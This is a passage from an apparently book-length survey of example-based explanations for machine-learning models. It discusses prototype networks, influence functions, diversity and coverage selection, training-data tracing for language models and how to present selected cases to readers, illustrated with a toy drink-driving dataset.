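An explanation of the form "this looks like that" works only if the reader also sees the likeness. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) shows two ways ProtoPNet's explanations can fail to meet this condition.

In one test, researchers changed pixels in correctly classified photos by at most 3% of their range, which people cannot see. The network still predicted the right species, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head with the bird's stomach. In a second test, they heavily compressed the training photos of half the species. When they later gave the trained network uncompressed photos of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two versions look alike to people. The network had partly learned to recognise traces of compression, which the explanation did not reveal.

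The first failure requires somebody to tamper with the photo. The second is more worrying because it could happen by accident, for instance if two hospitals save their scans in different formats. Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training on altered images makes the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, a related network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, they report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant, and conclude that there is a gap between people's ratings and the network's scores here too. That conclusion seems too strong. The p-values fit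 a comparison of ten points, probably the ten prototypes in order of score, in which case a negative correlation would mean that people's ratings agreed with the network's scores. With ten points, even −0.52 could be chance, so the ProtoPNet result is better read as inconclusive.

After seeing the explanations, people also believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones, so the explanations helped only somewhat in spotting errors.

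Later networks have not clearly improved on this. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people saw 1,156 pairs of matches from different networks and chose the match in each pair whose patch looked more like its prototype. ProtoPNet came second, ahead of most of its successors.

Several groups have tried to close the gap. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a note on which visual trait, such as hue, texture or contrast, produced a high similarity score. This would help a reader who wonders what two differently shaped birds have in common. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, survey 53 papers and describe other remedies. Some networks show several patches for each prototype so the reader can look for what they share, and some developers retrain the prototypes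 using human feedback. The network PIP-Net can abstain when nothing matches well. Elhadri and colleagues point out that readers shown several patches still have to guess the shared trait, and judge that the gap "remains unresolved".

### Feature-guided neighbour selection

Ford and Keane use typical cases to help people who don't know a field notice a model's errors. Their feature-guided neighbour selection changes only which training cases the reader sees, not the network. They cite *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), in which people who explained a misclassified image tended to change it a lot and move it closer to the class prototype, rather than make the smallest change that would work.

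The method takes six steps:

1. For each training image, LIME, a feature-attribution method, finds the small regions that matter most to the network's prediction.
2. The program combines the results for 1,000 images per class and keeps the regions that recur in roughly the same place.
3. It blanks out each region and measures how much the network's confidence changes across the class, using a second method called SAGE. It drops regions that make little difference.
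4. It sorts the remaining regions into seven groups by shape, keeps the most important one from each group and removes any that largely overlap.
5. It makes a prototype of each class by taking the median of every pixel over all training images in the class.
6. It ranks training images of the predicted class by how closely they match the prototype within the chosen regions, and shows the best three.

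The ranking in the last step uses this loss, where a lower value is better:

L = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

N is a training image, P is the class prototype, and Mᵢ is a mask that is 1 for pixels inside region i and 0 for pixels outside it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the prototype has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and one mask covers the first two pixels. The loss is 0.2² + 0² = 0.04. The large difference in the third pixel isn't added because the mask excludes that pixel. Ford and Keane set ρ to 1, but any positive value would give the same ranking because it multiplies every loss equally.

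They compared the selected images with those of an ordinary twin system, which picks the nearest neighbours by the network's contributions. They used 50 right and 50 wrong predictions:

| Average distance | Feature-guided selection | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| From query to selected images | 6.87 | 4.92 |
| From selected images to class prototype | 4.14 | 5.55 |

The method thus gives up closeness to the query for closeness to the prototype, as intended. Ford and Keane also take the second row as a sign of better alignment with the model's internal representation of the class. That row isn't good evidence of such alignment, because the prototype is a median of pixels and would be the same for any network trained on those images. The network affects the ranking only through the masks.

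A median of pixels also needs images that line up. It gives a recognisable digit when every digit is centred, but it would give a blur for photos of birds in different poses. Ford and Keane acknowledge that they tested only one dataset of clean, centred digits, and that the method may work less well on natural images.

### The study with Kannada digits

In the Kannada study described in the section on filtering, the 98 participants saw either three feature-guided examples or three nearest neighbours with each of the 36 predictions. The table sets the ratings beside the study's other results:

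| Measure | Feature-guided selection | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of right predictions (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Rating of wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Share of predictions judged correctly | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Share judged incorrectly | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Seconds per prediction | 12.93 | 15.68 |

(The shares don't add up to 1, presumably because some people chose the middle of the scale.)

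Feature-guided examples hardly changed the ratings of correct predictions, so they did not simply make people more distrustful. Participants who saw them were also faster. The improvement is modest, though, and the two groups did not differ in how helpful they found their examples or how much they trusted the system. Both groups rated the examples as less helpful for wrong predictions (a little over 3) than for correct ones (more than 4).

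### Whether the query affects the choice

The loss contains the training image, the prototype and the masks, but not the query. So if the program ranks every training image in the predicted class, all queries with the same prediction get the same three examples. Among the drinkers, ranking by closeness to the composite would give A, B and D to everyone predicted "over", whether they drank 7 units or 17. In the study, six digits with three examples each would give at most 18 different images.

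Ford and Keane's description is ambiguous about which instances the method ranks. They write that it ranks "all training instances" in the class, and their sixth step is the same. But they also write that a nearest-neighbour search first retrieves candidates from the predicted class, and that the new loss replaces the search's ranking. They don't give the number of candidates, which matters because with only three the reader would see the ordinary neighbours in a different order, while with the whole class the query would have no effect. The published distances could fit either a ranking of the whole class or a long shortlist.

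If the program ranks the whole class, the examples explain only the class. A perfectly written 4 and a scribble misclassified as a 4 would get the same examples, which wouldn't help the reader work out why the network got the scribble wrong. With a shortlist, the examples would give the reader a little information about the decision, because they would come from the part of the class that the network treats as similar to the query.

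The examples could still help people find errors, because the reader makes the comparison that the formula leaves out. If so, a printed chart with three typical examples of each digit might work just as well. Testing a third group with such a chart would have shown whether the regions, masks and attribution methods add anything.

### Checking a prediction or defending it

Nearest neighbours can hide an error by resembling the query too closely. When Kenny and Keane's network misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, the nearest training images were odd-looking 0s that resembled 6s. They help an expert understand the mistake, but someone who had never seen these digits might take them as proof that the network was right. Three ordinary 0s would reveal the error because they would look nothing like the query.

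The same thing happens with a 70 kg person who drank 7 units. The classifier predicts "over", but the formula assumed earlier (350 × units ÷ body weight) gives a breath reading of 35, just under the limit of 36. The person in the typical case, A, drank almost twice as much, which is a good reason to doubt the prediction.

Typical cases can also cast doubt on predictions that are correct but unusual. A 70 kg person who drank 9 units would have a reading of 45, well over the limit, but would have drunk 4 units less than A. The marginal case, B, is much more useful here because B drank the same amount, weighed 6 kg more and was still over the limit. Ford and Keane found no such loss of confidence in correct predictions, but an average over 18 of them could hide a few unusual digits that people wrongly rejected.

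So a typical case is better for someone who is still deciding whether to believe the model, and a marginal case is better for someone who has good reason to believe it and has to convince another person. Methods such as KLEOR search for the most convincing case of the predicted class whether or not the prediction is right, so they are risky to use for finding errors. Ford and Keane cite the earlier work on cases near the boundary approvingly, but they compared their typical cases only with nearest neighbours, so nobody has yet tested whether people catch more errors with typical cases than with marginal ones.

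## Training cases that influenced the prediction, and choosing a small set of them

A typical case describes the predicted class and a marginal case supports an argument for it, but the model might have made the same prediction without either in its training data. A training case's *influence* is how much the model's output would change if a developer removed the case, or gave it more weight, and retrained the model. Poché and colleagues picture an influential case as one that bends the decision boundary.

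### Removing cases from the vote

Retraining k-NN without a case only requires deleting its row from the data. The table shows how each deletion changes the 3-NN vote for the 70 kg query, where "over" leads by 2.65.

| Removed | Similarity to query | Cases that now vote | Lead for "over" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.975 | B, D, C | 0.90 | −1.75 |
| B | 0.875 | A, D, C | 1.00 | −1.65 |
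| D | 0.80 | A, B, C | 1.075 | −1.575 |
| C | 0.775 | A, B, D | 2.65 | 0 |
| E, F or G | 0.65 to 0.70 | A, B, D | 2.65 | 0 |
| A and B | | D, C, G | −0.675 | −3.325 |

Removing D cuts the lead by more than half. C is nearly as similar to the query as D, but it has no vote, so removing it has no effect.

Removing any single case doesn't change the prediction, but removing any two of A, B and D does. Measuring one case at a time can therefore be misleading, especially when the data contain near-copies. If the data held a second record identical to A, removing one of the two would cut the lead by only 0.175, because the other would still vote. Removing both would cut it by 1.925, so a reader who saw only the first number would wrongly conclude that A hardly mattered.

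### The influence function, term by term

Retraining a neural network once for each of 50,000 cases is impractical. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a technique from statistics to estimate the result without retraining.

Training looks for parameters that minimise the average *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the model fits a case. Removing one of n cases means lowering its weight in that average from 1/n to zero. Koh and Liang calculate how the parameters would respond to a very small change in the weight, then assume that the full change has a proportionally larger effect:

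change in the query's loss on removal ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(query)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(case)

The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(case) is the case's gradient, which measures how hard, and in which direction, the case pulls on the model's parameters.
- H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a move in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull into an actual shift of the parameters.
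- ∇L(query)ᵀ converts that shift into a change in the query's loss.
- 1/n is the weight that the case loses.

The query has no true label, so a developer uses the loss for the predicted class. If the result is positive, this loss would rise without the case, so the case supports the prediction.

The formula is easy to check on a simple classifier that learns the average "over" drinker and the average "under" drinker, and gives each query the class of the nearer average. The average "over" drinker had 10.75 units and weighed 67 kg. If the loss is half the squared distance from this average, with each attribute measured as a percentage of its range, H has no effect. The influence score (before dividing by n) is then found by multiplying the case's offset from the average by the query's offset on each attribute and adding the products. The query's offsets are 6.25 on units and 5 on weight, and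 A's are 11.25 and 5, so A's score is 11.25 × 6.25 + 5 × 5 ≈ 95.

| Case | Offset (units, weight) | Influence score | Estimated change in loss (score ÷ 4) | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.25, 5 | 95 | +24 | +40 |
| B | −8.75, 15 | 20 | +5 | +24 |
| D | 36.25, −5 | 202 | +50 | +142 |
| F | −38.75, −15 | −317 | −79 | −10 |

The ranking has little to do with similarity. D scores twice as high as A. F is labelled "over" but has a negative score, because its misprinted 3 units move the average away from the query. Koh and Liang found a real example in handwritten digits, where one image of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

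The estimates have the right signs, but their sizes are inaccurate. The estimate for F is impossible because the loss starts at 32 and can't fall below zero. The formula extends a slope in a straight line, which is inaccurate over a step as large as removing one case out of four. With thousands of cases, each removal is a smaller step and the error shrinks. Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per pixel for each digit. For 500 training images, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining.

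### Known failures in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. This is reasonable for logistic regression but generally false for neural networks.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) removed training cases from networks of various sizes, continued training, and compared the results with the influence-function estimates. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet50, a much deeper network. For a tiny network that classified flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 when it didn't. For two photos from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15.

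But at that scale, retraining is a poor way to measure one image's influence. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more rounds on all of the images, the loss on one test photo fell by 0.679. One training image out of 1.2 million presumably affects that loss far less, so the extra training would hide its effect.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, draw a more favourable conclusion. They divide the mismatch with retraining into five parts, of which three are differences in what the two procedures measure:

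- Retraining from scratch starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones.
- In practice, programmers add a *damping* term to H so that they can invert it, and this keeps the parameters close to their trained values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so further training changes the model even if nobody removes anything.

The other two parts are genuine errors. One comes from the straight-line estimate and the other from inverting H only approximately. Bae and colleagues found that these errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

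They conclude that influence functions answer a different question fairly accurately, namely how the trained model would change if it stopped fitting this case while a penalty kept its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. They call the answer the *proximal Bregman response function*. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) introduces it as a response to the original version's poor performance in practice.

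An influence estimate that holds the rest of the model nearly fixed is sensible for finding mislabelled data, one of the uses Bae and colleagues have in mind, but less suitable for explaining a prediction. Someone who learns that case B influenced a prediction will probably assume that the model would have been less sure if it had been trained without B, which the estimate doesn't establish. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the training data.

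### Outliers at the top of the ranking

F, the record with the misprint, has the largest score in the table above. Badly fitted cases typically score high because their long gradients multiply their influence on every query. F's offset from the average has length 41.6, while A's has length 12.3. Mislabelled cases also score high, because the model's prediction disagrees with the label, which makes the gradient long.

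In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used a network that classifies photos and found the five most influential training photos for each of 10,000 test photos. These 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different photos, and the network gave their labels an average probability of just 0.511.

Their correction, *relative influence*, divides a case's influence by the distance that the parameters would move:

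relative influence = influence ÷ ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(case)‖

This finds the case that affects the query most for a given amount of change to the whole model. It ranks cases by the angle between their pull and the query's, regardless of the length of the case's pull. The cosine measure that did best in Hanawa and colleagues' tests also ignores length. A second version limits the change in the model's losses rather than in its parameters, and divides the case's influence on the query by the square root of its influence on itself.

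For the drinkers, the relative influences are 7.7 for A, 1.2 for B, 5.5 for D and −7.6 for F. A moves from third place to first, and F drops only to second because its direction is almost exactly opposite to the query's. The correction therefore removes the advantage of a long gradient, but it doesn't detect errors.

With relative influence, about 26,430 different photos filled the 50,000 places, and the average probability of their labels rose to 0.928. Barshan and colleagues consider these better explanations for an end user but acknowledge that someone debugging the model may want the high-loss cases. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) add in *AIDE* that an outlier can be the best explanation for another outlier. This fits the earlier spam test, in which suppressing high-loss cases largely hid the planted rule.

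### Redundant cases and selection for diversity

A set of good cases isn't necessarily a good set. If five photos show nearly the same coat, the last four add little. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, therefore look for the set S of a fixed size that maximises

I(S) + γ R(S)

I(S) is the total influence of the selected cases, R(S) measures their diversity, and γ sets the weight given to diversity. In its simplest version, R(S) falls as the cases become more similar to one another.

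Suppose we can show only two of the three drinkers who voted. The table uses their influence on the vote and gives diversity a weight of 2.

| Pair | Total influence | Similarity to each other | Influence − 2 × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.40 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| A and D | 3.325 | 0.825 | 1.675 |
| B and D | 3.225 | 0.675 | 1.875 |

B and D are the best pair, although A has the most influence. Large datasets have too many possible sets to check, so the program repeatedly adds the case that raises the total most, as MMD-critic does. Here it would start with A and then add B, missing the best pair. For suitable measures of influence and diversity, this shortcut achieves at least 63% of the best possible total, and usually much more.

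The total influence in the table is also an approximation. The influences of A and B add up to 3.40, but removing both cases reduces the lead by 3.325. The error can be much larger. If the training set contained two identical copies of A, their influences would add up to 0.35, but removing both would reduce the lead by 1.925. Bhatt and colleagues found that adding up influences works well as long as the set is not too large.

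On photos of clothing, accepting 10% less influence gave 50% more diversity. Bhatt and colleagues also showed 20 people a few points from an artificial dataset, coloured by predicted class, and asked them to draw the decision boundary. With ten points, the similarity between the drawn and true boundaries (1 is perfect) was 0.99 for diverse influential points, 0.39 for the most influential points and 0.33 for random points. The result is encouraging, but the boundary was a straight line in two dimensions, and only ten people saw the ten-point version.

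People rated the model's trustworthiness at 4.1 out of 5 after seeing a diverse set of photos, compared with 2.6 after seeing the most influential ones. Both sets seem to have come from the same model, and if so, the difference shows only that the choice of cases affects trust. For explaining a single misclassified photo, half of the participants preferred the diverse set, 30% preferred relative influence and 20% preferred plain influence. One participant complained that a diverse set could contain "conflicting" items that are hard to compare.

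AIDE, the method by Nematov and colleagues, adds similarity to the query. It first discards all cases except those with unusually strong influence, then scores a set by 0.2 × influence + 0.8 × similarity to the query, summed over the cases, plus 0.5 × diversity. It does this separately for four groups:

| | Supports the prediction | Opposes the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same class as predicted | Cases like the query with the same outcome | Cases that show how the query differs from its predicted class |
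| Different class | Cases the query would have to resemble to get the other outcome | Cases that suggest the other outcome was right |

F would be in the top right group, since it was over the limit but counts against the prediction. For a prediction that the user believes is correct, AIDE shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows the supporting cases from the predicted class and the opposing cases from the other class. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups. For example, if a model had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, snow should appear in the supporting photos of wolves but not in the supporting photos of huskies.

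This way of organising cases is useful to a developer who already knows the right answer. Other users would have to judge whether the prediction is correct before they see the cases, and many of them want an explanation because they can't make that judgement.

### Selection for coverage

Bhatt and colleagues admit that if the influential cases are outliers, their method will choose a diverse set of outliers. An outlier is unlike the other cases, so it always adds diversity.

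*Coverage* instead rewards a set for resembling the cases it leaves out. The usual formula is *facility location*, named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby:

F(S) = Σᵢ max_{j ∈ S} sim(i, j)

For each candidate i, the formula takes the similarity to the most similar case in the set S, then adds up these values over all candidates. With the three voters as candidates, A is the best single choice, with a total of 1 + 0.85 + 0.825 = 2.675. Adding B would raise the total to 2.825 and adding D would raise it to 2.85, so the program picks A and D. B is more influential than D, but A already represents B fairly well.

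In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth combine coverage with influence. Their program takes the 100 top-ranked training examples and repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

(gain in coverage + 1)^λ ÷ cost^(1−λ)

The cost runs from 1 for the most influential of the 100 examples to 100 for the least. With λ = 0 the program selects examples by influence alone, and with λ = 1 by coverage alone.

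### A score for the whole selection

Schoenegger and Roth also propose a way to score a selection without retraining the model. Much as SimplEx rebuilds a query's embedding from several cases, they try to rebuild the query's gradient as a weighted mixture of the selected examples' gradients. The *selection relevance score* is

10 × log₁₀ (average squared length of the query's gradient ÷ average squared length of the error)

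The score is in decibels (dB). A score of 0 dB means the mixture is no better than a list of zeros. At 20 dB the squared error is a hundredth of the gradient's squared length, and at −20 dB it is a hundred times the squared length.

They tested three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, which they had trained to follow instructions. The pool contained about 86,600 training examples, and there were 1,000 queries. Two of the ranking methods use gradients: DataInf approximates influence functions, and LESS compares the directions of gradients. The third, BM25, is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. These are the average scores in dB for selections of ten:

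| How the program chose the ten examples | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| Influence and coverage (λ = 0.5) | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
| Coverage only (λ = 1) | −19.54 | −19.28 | 15.50 |
| DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| AIDE, without class labels | −20.70 | −20.39 | 22.08 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Bottom of the ranking | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

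Coverage improves the gradient-based selections by 2 to 3 dB, but they remain far worse than random ones. With DataInf, DIVINE does better than coverage. With BM25, a balance of word overlap and coverage does best, although BM25 doesn't use the model. A score of 30 dB is remarkably high for a mixture of ten gradients with thousands of numbers each. This may be because the queries came from the same instruction dataset as the pool, so some may have near-copies in it with almost the same gradient.

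To check the score, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one more step on the selected examples and measured whether its original answer became more likely than after a step on random examples. The correlation between this result and the score was only 0.09 over all selections, but 0.58 among selections above 0 dB. They take the second figure as evidence that a high score predicts real support for the answer.

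But this result depends on BM25. Among selections above 0 dB, the correlations for the three models ranged from 0.48 to 0.53 with BM25, from −0.42 to −0.06 with DataInf, and from −0.38 to −0.06 with LESS. So with DataInf and LESS, which estimate influence while BM25 does not, a higher score went with slightly to moderately less support.

### Does the score reward examples that carry no information?

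The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where the *least* influential examples beat random ones. Schoenegger and Roth argue that this makes sense because removing such examples is the least likely to change the model's prediction. By that reasoning, though, an example with no connection to the query would be an excellent explanation.

The way they calculate the weights suggests another reason. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the selection contains only one example, whose weight therefore has to be 1:

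| Example's gradient | Relation to the query | Score with a weight of 1 | Score with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.01) | unrelated direction, tiny | 0.0 dB | 0 dB |
| (10, 0) | same direction, ten times as long | −19.1 dB | perfect |

The first example carries no information about the query, but its score is almost exactly zero because adding something tiny does no harm. The second moves the model in exactly the right direction but scores very badly because it moves it too far.

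The real scores look rather similar. At −22.87 dB, the error is about 14 times as long as the query's gradient. Since the weights are nonnegative and add up to one, some of the selected gradients must be at least about 13 times as long as the query's. The low scores of influential examples may therefore come from the length of their gradients rather than their direction, and near-zero gradients would produce the −0.14 dB of the least influential ones. But Schoenegger and Roth scaled gradients to equal length when ranking the examples, so a short gradient alone would not put an example at the bottom, which counts against this explanation.

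The method of finding the weights may make the problem worse. Schoenegger and Roth calculate the best unrestricted weights, then move them to the nearest values that meet both conditions. These are generally not the best weights that meet the conditions. If the unrestricted weights are all close to zero, as they would be for long gradients, this step gives every example almost the same weight. In their appendix, 99% of the weights calculated this way are above zero, compared with 35% when weights can't be negative but needn't add up to one.

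The appendix also contains the best argument against this criticism. It reports that several other conditions, including unrestricted weights, made no substantial difference to the final rankings in preliminary experiments. If that holds for the comparison with random selection, the influential examples do point in unhelpful directions. But the appendix gives only statistics about the weights and no scores for the alternatives. With unrestricted weights, no selection could score below zero, so publishing those scores would largely settle whether the criticism is right.

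Until then, the results are decent evidence that adding coverage improves a selection, but only weak evidence that influential examples are worse than random ones. Schoenegger and Roth say a high score is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they leave user tests to others.

### Matching a language model's output to its training text

For a large language model, the pool can be trillions of words, and the easiest way to search it is for matching text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. For the largest one, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words). It takes five steps:

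1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's response that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, given how common their tokens are. For a response of 458 tokens, the average in their test, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts from the same document.
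5. It ranks the documents by BM25, using the prompt and the response as the search terms.

The training data are indexed in alphabetical order, so the search takes about 4.5 seconds. An expert rated the relevance of the documents from an early version on a scale of 0 to 3. The average was 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the first five.

If the model's output includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the reader can open a training document with the same words and check that document's source. The match doesn't show that the document caused the output. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it, although they chose text matching because they assumed that such documents are likely to be influential. When thousands of documents contain the same sentence, deleting the ten shown would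 probably change nothing, just as deleting one of two copies of A would barely affect the vote.

The matching itself can also produce errors. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping matches can create a highlighted passage that appears nowhere in the training data. If one document contains "the driver was over the limit" and another contains "over the limit by a small margin", the reader may see "the driver was over the limit by a small margin" highlighted as one passage. Renaming variables in code can cause the opposite error, in which a real match is split. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming broke longer snippets into short matches that many files shared, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

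The matched words may not be the ones that need explaining, either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. This may be partly because a decision takes few words.

### Estimating influence on a language model

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduces TrackStar, which estimates influence directly, and applies it to a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar was better than earlier gradient-based methods at finding both the texts that affected the model's predictions and the texts that state the fact in question, though BM25 was still better at finding the latter. A text can influence an answer without containing it, so someone looking for a source may need different documents from someone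 studying what caused the answer. Influential texts and texts that state the fact overlapped more for better models.

*Under the Influence* (2026) tests whether influence functions find training texts that share a particular property with the query. The texts they found were relevant on average but didn't always have the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method. A text can rank highly because it shares another feature with the query that tends to occur alongside the property.

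How well a data attribution method appears to work depends on the test. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common tests. The first checks whether a method ranks known supporting texts near the top, which word matching can do well without any information about the model. The second trains new models on random subsets of the data and checks whether the method predicts their outputs, which is much closer to a test of cause and effect.

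*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checks influence estimates for grammar by training 270 models, each with a different group of sentences removed from its training data. Removing groups matters because influence functions may miss sentences that have an effect only together. The paper cautions that the experiment doesn't show that the scores predict the size of a removal's effect. The models had 67 million parameters, and repeating the experiment with a model trained on trillions of tokens would be far too expensive.

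## Formatting the selected cases for a reader

After a program has selected its cases, a developer has to decide how to lay them out. The same record can give quite different impressions. Case B could appear as a raw row:

`9, 76, over`

It could appear in a table with a column of differences:

| | Query | Case B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units drunk | 12 | 9 | 3 fewer |
| Weight (kg) | 70 | 76 | 6 more |
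| True label | unknown | over | |

Or it could appear as a sentence: "B drank three units less than you and weighed six kilos more, but was still over the limit."

A reader has to know what the numbers in the raw row mean, compare them with the query and work out which differences matter. The table already shows the comparison. The sentence also contains an argument, because "still" implies that drinking less and weighing more both make a person less likely to be over the limit.

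That argument can be wrong even when the program copies the numbers correctly. For case F, the same template would produce "F drank nine units less than you and weighed twelve kilos less, but was still over the limit." The word "still" fits the units but not the weight, since lighter people are more likely to be over the limit. The sentence also makes the misprinted record look like the most impressive case in the data.

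### How many cases and which attributes

Extra cases are useful only if people read them, and a developer can't assume that anyone will reach the fifth case. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online study in which people made yes-or-no decisions with suggestions from an AI. Participants often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly did not look at them in detail, which surprised the researchers.

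A single case, though, is close to an anecdote. A reasonable compromise is to show two or three cases in full and summarise a larger group in one line. For the 70 kg query, that line could be "three of the five most similar people were over the limit". This accounts for C and G, who were under the limit, without adding two more rows.

Choosing which attributes to show involves a similar compromise. After seeing an expert struggle with 14 attributes, Cummins and Bridge suggest highlighting the important ones or leaving out the unimportant ones. But they warn that users may then fear "that the wool is being pulled over their eyes".

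Sometimes the users would be right. If an explanation showed only F's weight, 58 kg, F would look like an ordinary light person who was over the limit, and nobody would notice the 3 units. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study with 25 participants in which removing irrelevant features was one of three changes that improved people's mental models. That result supports leaving out only the attributes the model doesn't use.

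The display should at least show how many attributes it leaves out and let the reader view them. The same review cites a study in which non-experts were unhappy with static explanations and preferred ones they could discuss.

### Ranges, categories and missing values

Ranges are easier to read than exact values and avoid false precision, since few people leaving a pub know exactly how much they drank. But ranges can hide the difference that makes a case useful. Suppose the display groups units into 8–12 and 13–17. B and the query then fall in the same range, so the reader can't see that B drank less. A drank only one unit more than the query but falls in a different range, so A looks less similar to the query than B does.

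*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment comparing single values with ranges in counterfactual explanations. The researchers showed each kind of explanation as sentences, as a table and as a visual display. This is a good design because it separates the effect of using ranges from the effect of the format.

Categories need an order before a table can show how far apart they are. Cummins and Bridge suggest ordering meals as none, snack, lunch and full meal, so that "none" has a similarity of 2/3 to "snack" and 1/3 to "lunch". The column of differences could then show "one step bigger" instead of "different".

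A missing value should appear as "not recorded", because a blank in the column of differences looks like no difference. It also needs a different label from "not applicable", as in the credit data.

### Attributes that count against the prediction

David McSherry built ProCon to keep readers from assuming that everything in a supporting case supports the prediction. As Nugent and Cunningham describe it, ProCon shows the user which attribute values are evidence for the predicted class and which are evidence against it. It identifies them with naive Bayes, a simple model that compares how common each value is in each class and treats the attributes as independent.

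A numeric attribute first needs a threshold. A threshold of 8 units separates the seven drinkers fairly well, since three of the four "over" drinkers had at least that much and none of the three "under" drinkers did. A threshold of 80 kg separates them perfectly, with every "over" drinker below it. This kind of display would mark both of B's values as supporting "over". For F, it would mark 58 kg as supporting and 3 units as opposing, which might lead a reader to ask how F was over the limit after drinking so little.

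One weakness of ProCon is that it uses the same set of marks for every query. Nugent and Cunningham object that a global model can misdescribe the system it is meant to explain, and they cite a criticism that ProCon may miss interactions between attributes. For example, it would mark a low body weight as evidence for "over" even for someone who drank nothing.

McSherry also argues that a similarity may not strengthen a conclusion if the shared value counts against it. This seems only partly right. If the people described in the query and the case both ate a full meal, and the person in the case was still over the limit, the reader learns that a full meal was not enough to keep that person under it.

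Marking the differences is more useful for an all-the-more argument. Both of B's differences from the query strengthen the argument for "over", and both of D's weaken it, because D drank more and weighed less. F has one difference that strengthens the argument and one that weakens it.

### The true label beside the model's prediction

Each case should come with both its true label and the model's prediction for it. Suppose the model predicts "over" for the query, and the reader sees a similar person. There are four possibilities:

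| Model prediction for the case | True label | What the reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| over | over | The model was right about a similar person. |
| over | under | The model raised a false alarm about a similar person, and may be doing it again. |
| under | over | The model missed a similar person who was over the limit. |
| under | under | The model was right, and puts this person on the other side of the boundary from the query. |

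Readers can see where the model failed on cases like the query only if the display includes both true labels and predictions. With only true labels, the first and third rows look the same, as do the second and fourth, so the reader learns what happened to similar people but not whether the model got them right. With only predictions, the first two rows look the same, so five false alarms would look like five confirmations. The credit-risk table includes both columns, which is why the reader can see that the model wrongly rated one borrower "Bad".

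The direction of an error also matters. A false alarm on a similar person, where the model wrongly predicted "over", is a reason to doubt a new "over" prediction. A miss suggests that the model predicts "under" too often for people like this, which if anything makes an "over" prediction more credible.

The developer should calculate the prediction shown for each case with that case left out of training, or show held-out cases instead. Most models do better on their training data, so a column of ordinary predictions on training cases will contain too few errors. With B left out, the prediction is "under", and the reader can see that the classifier is unreliable in this region.

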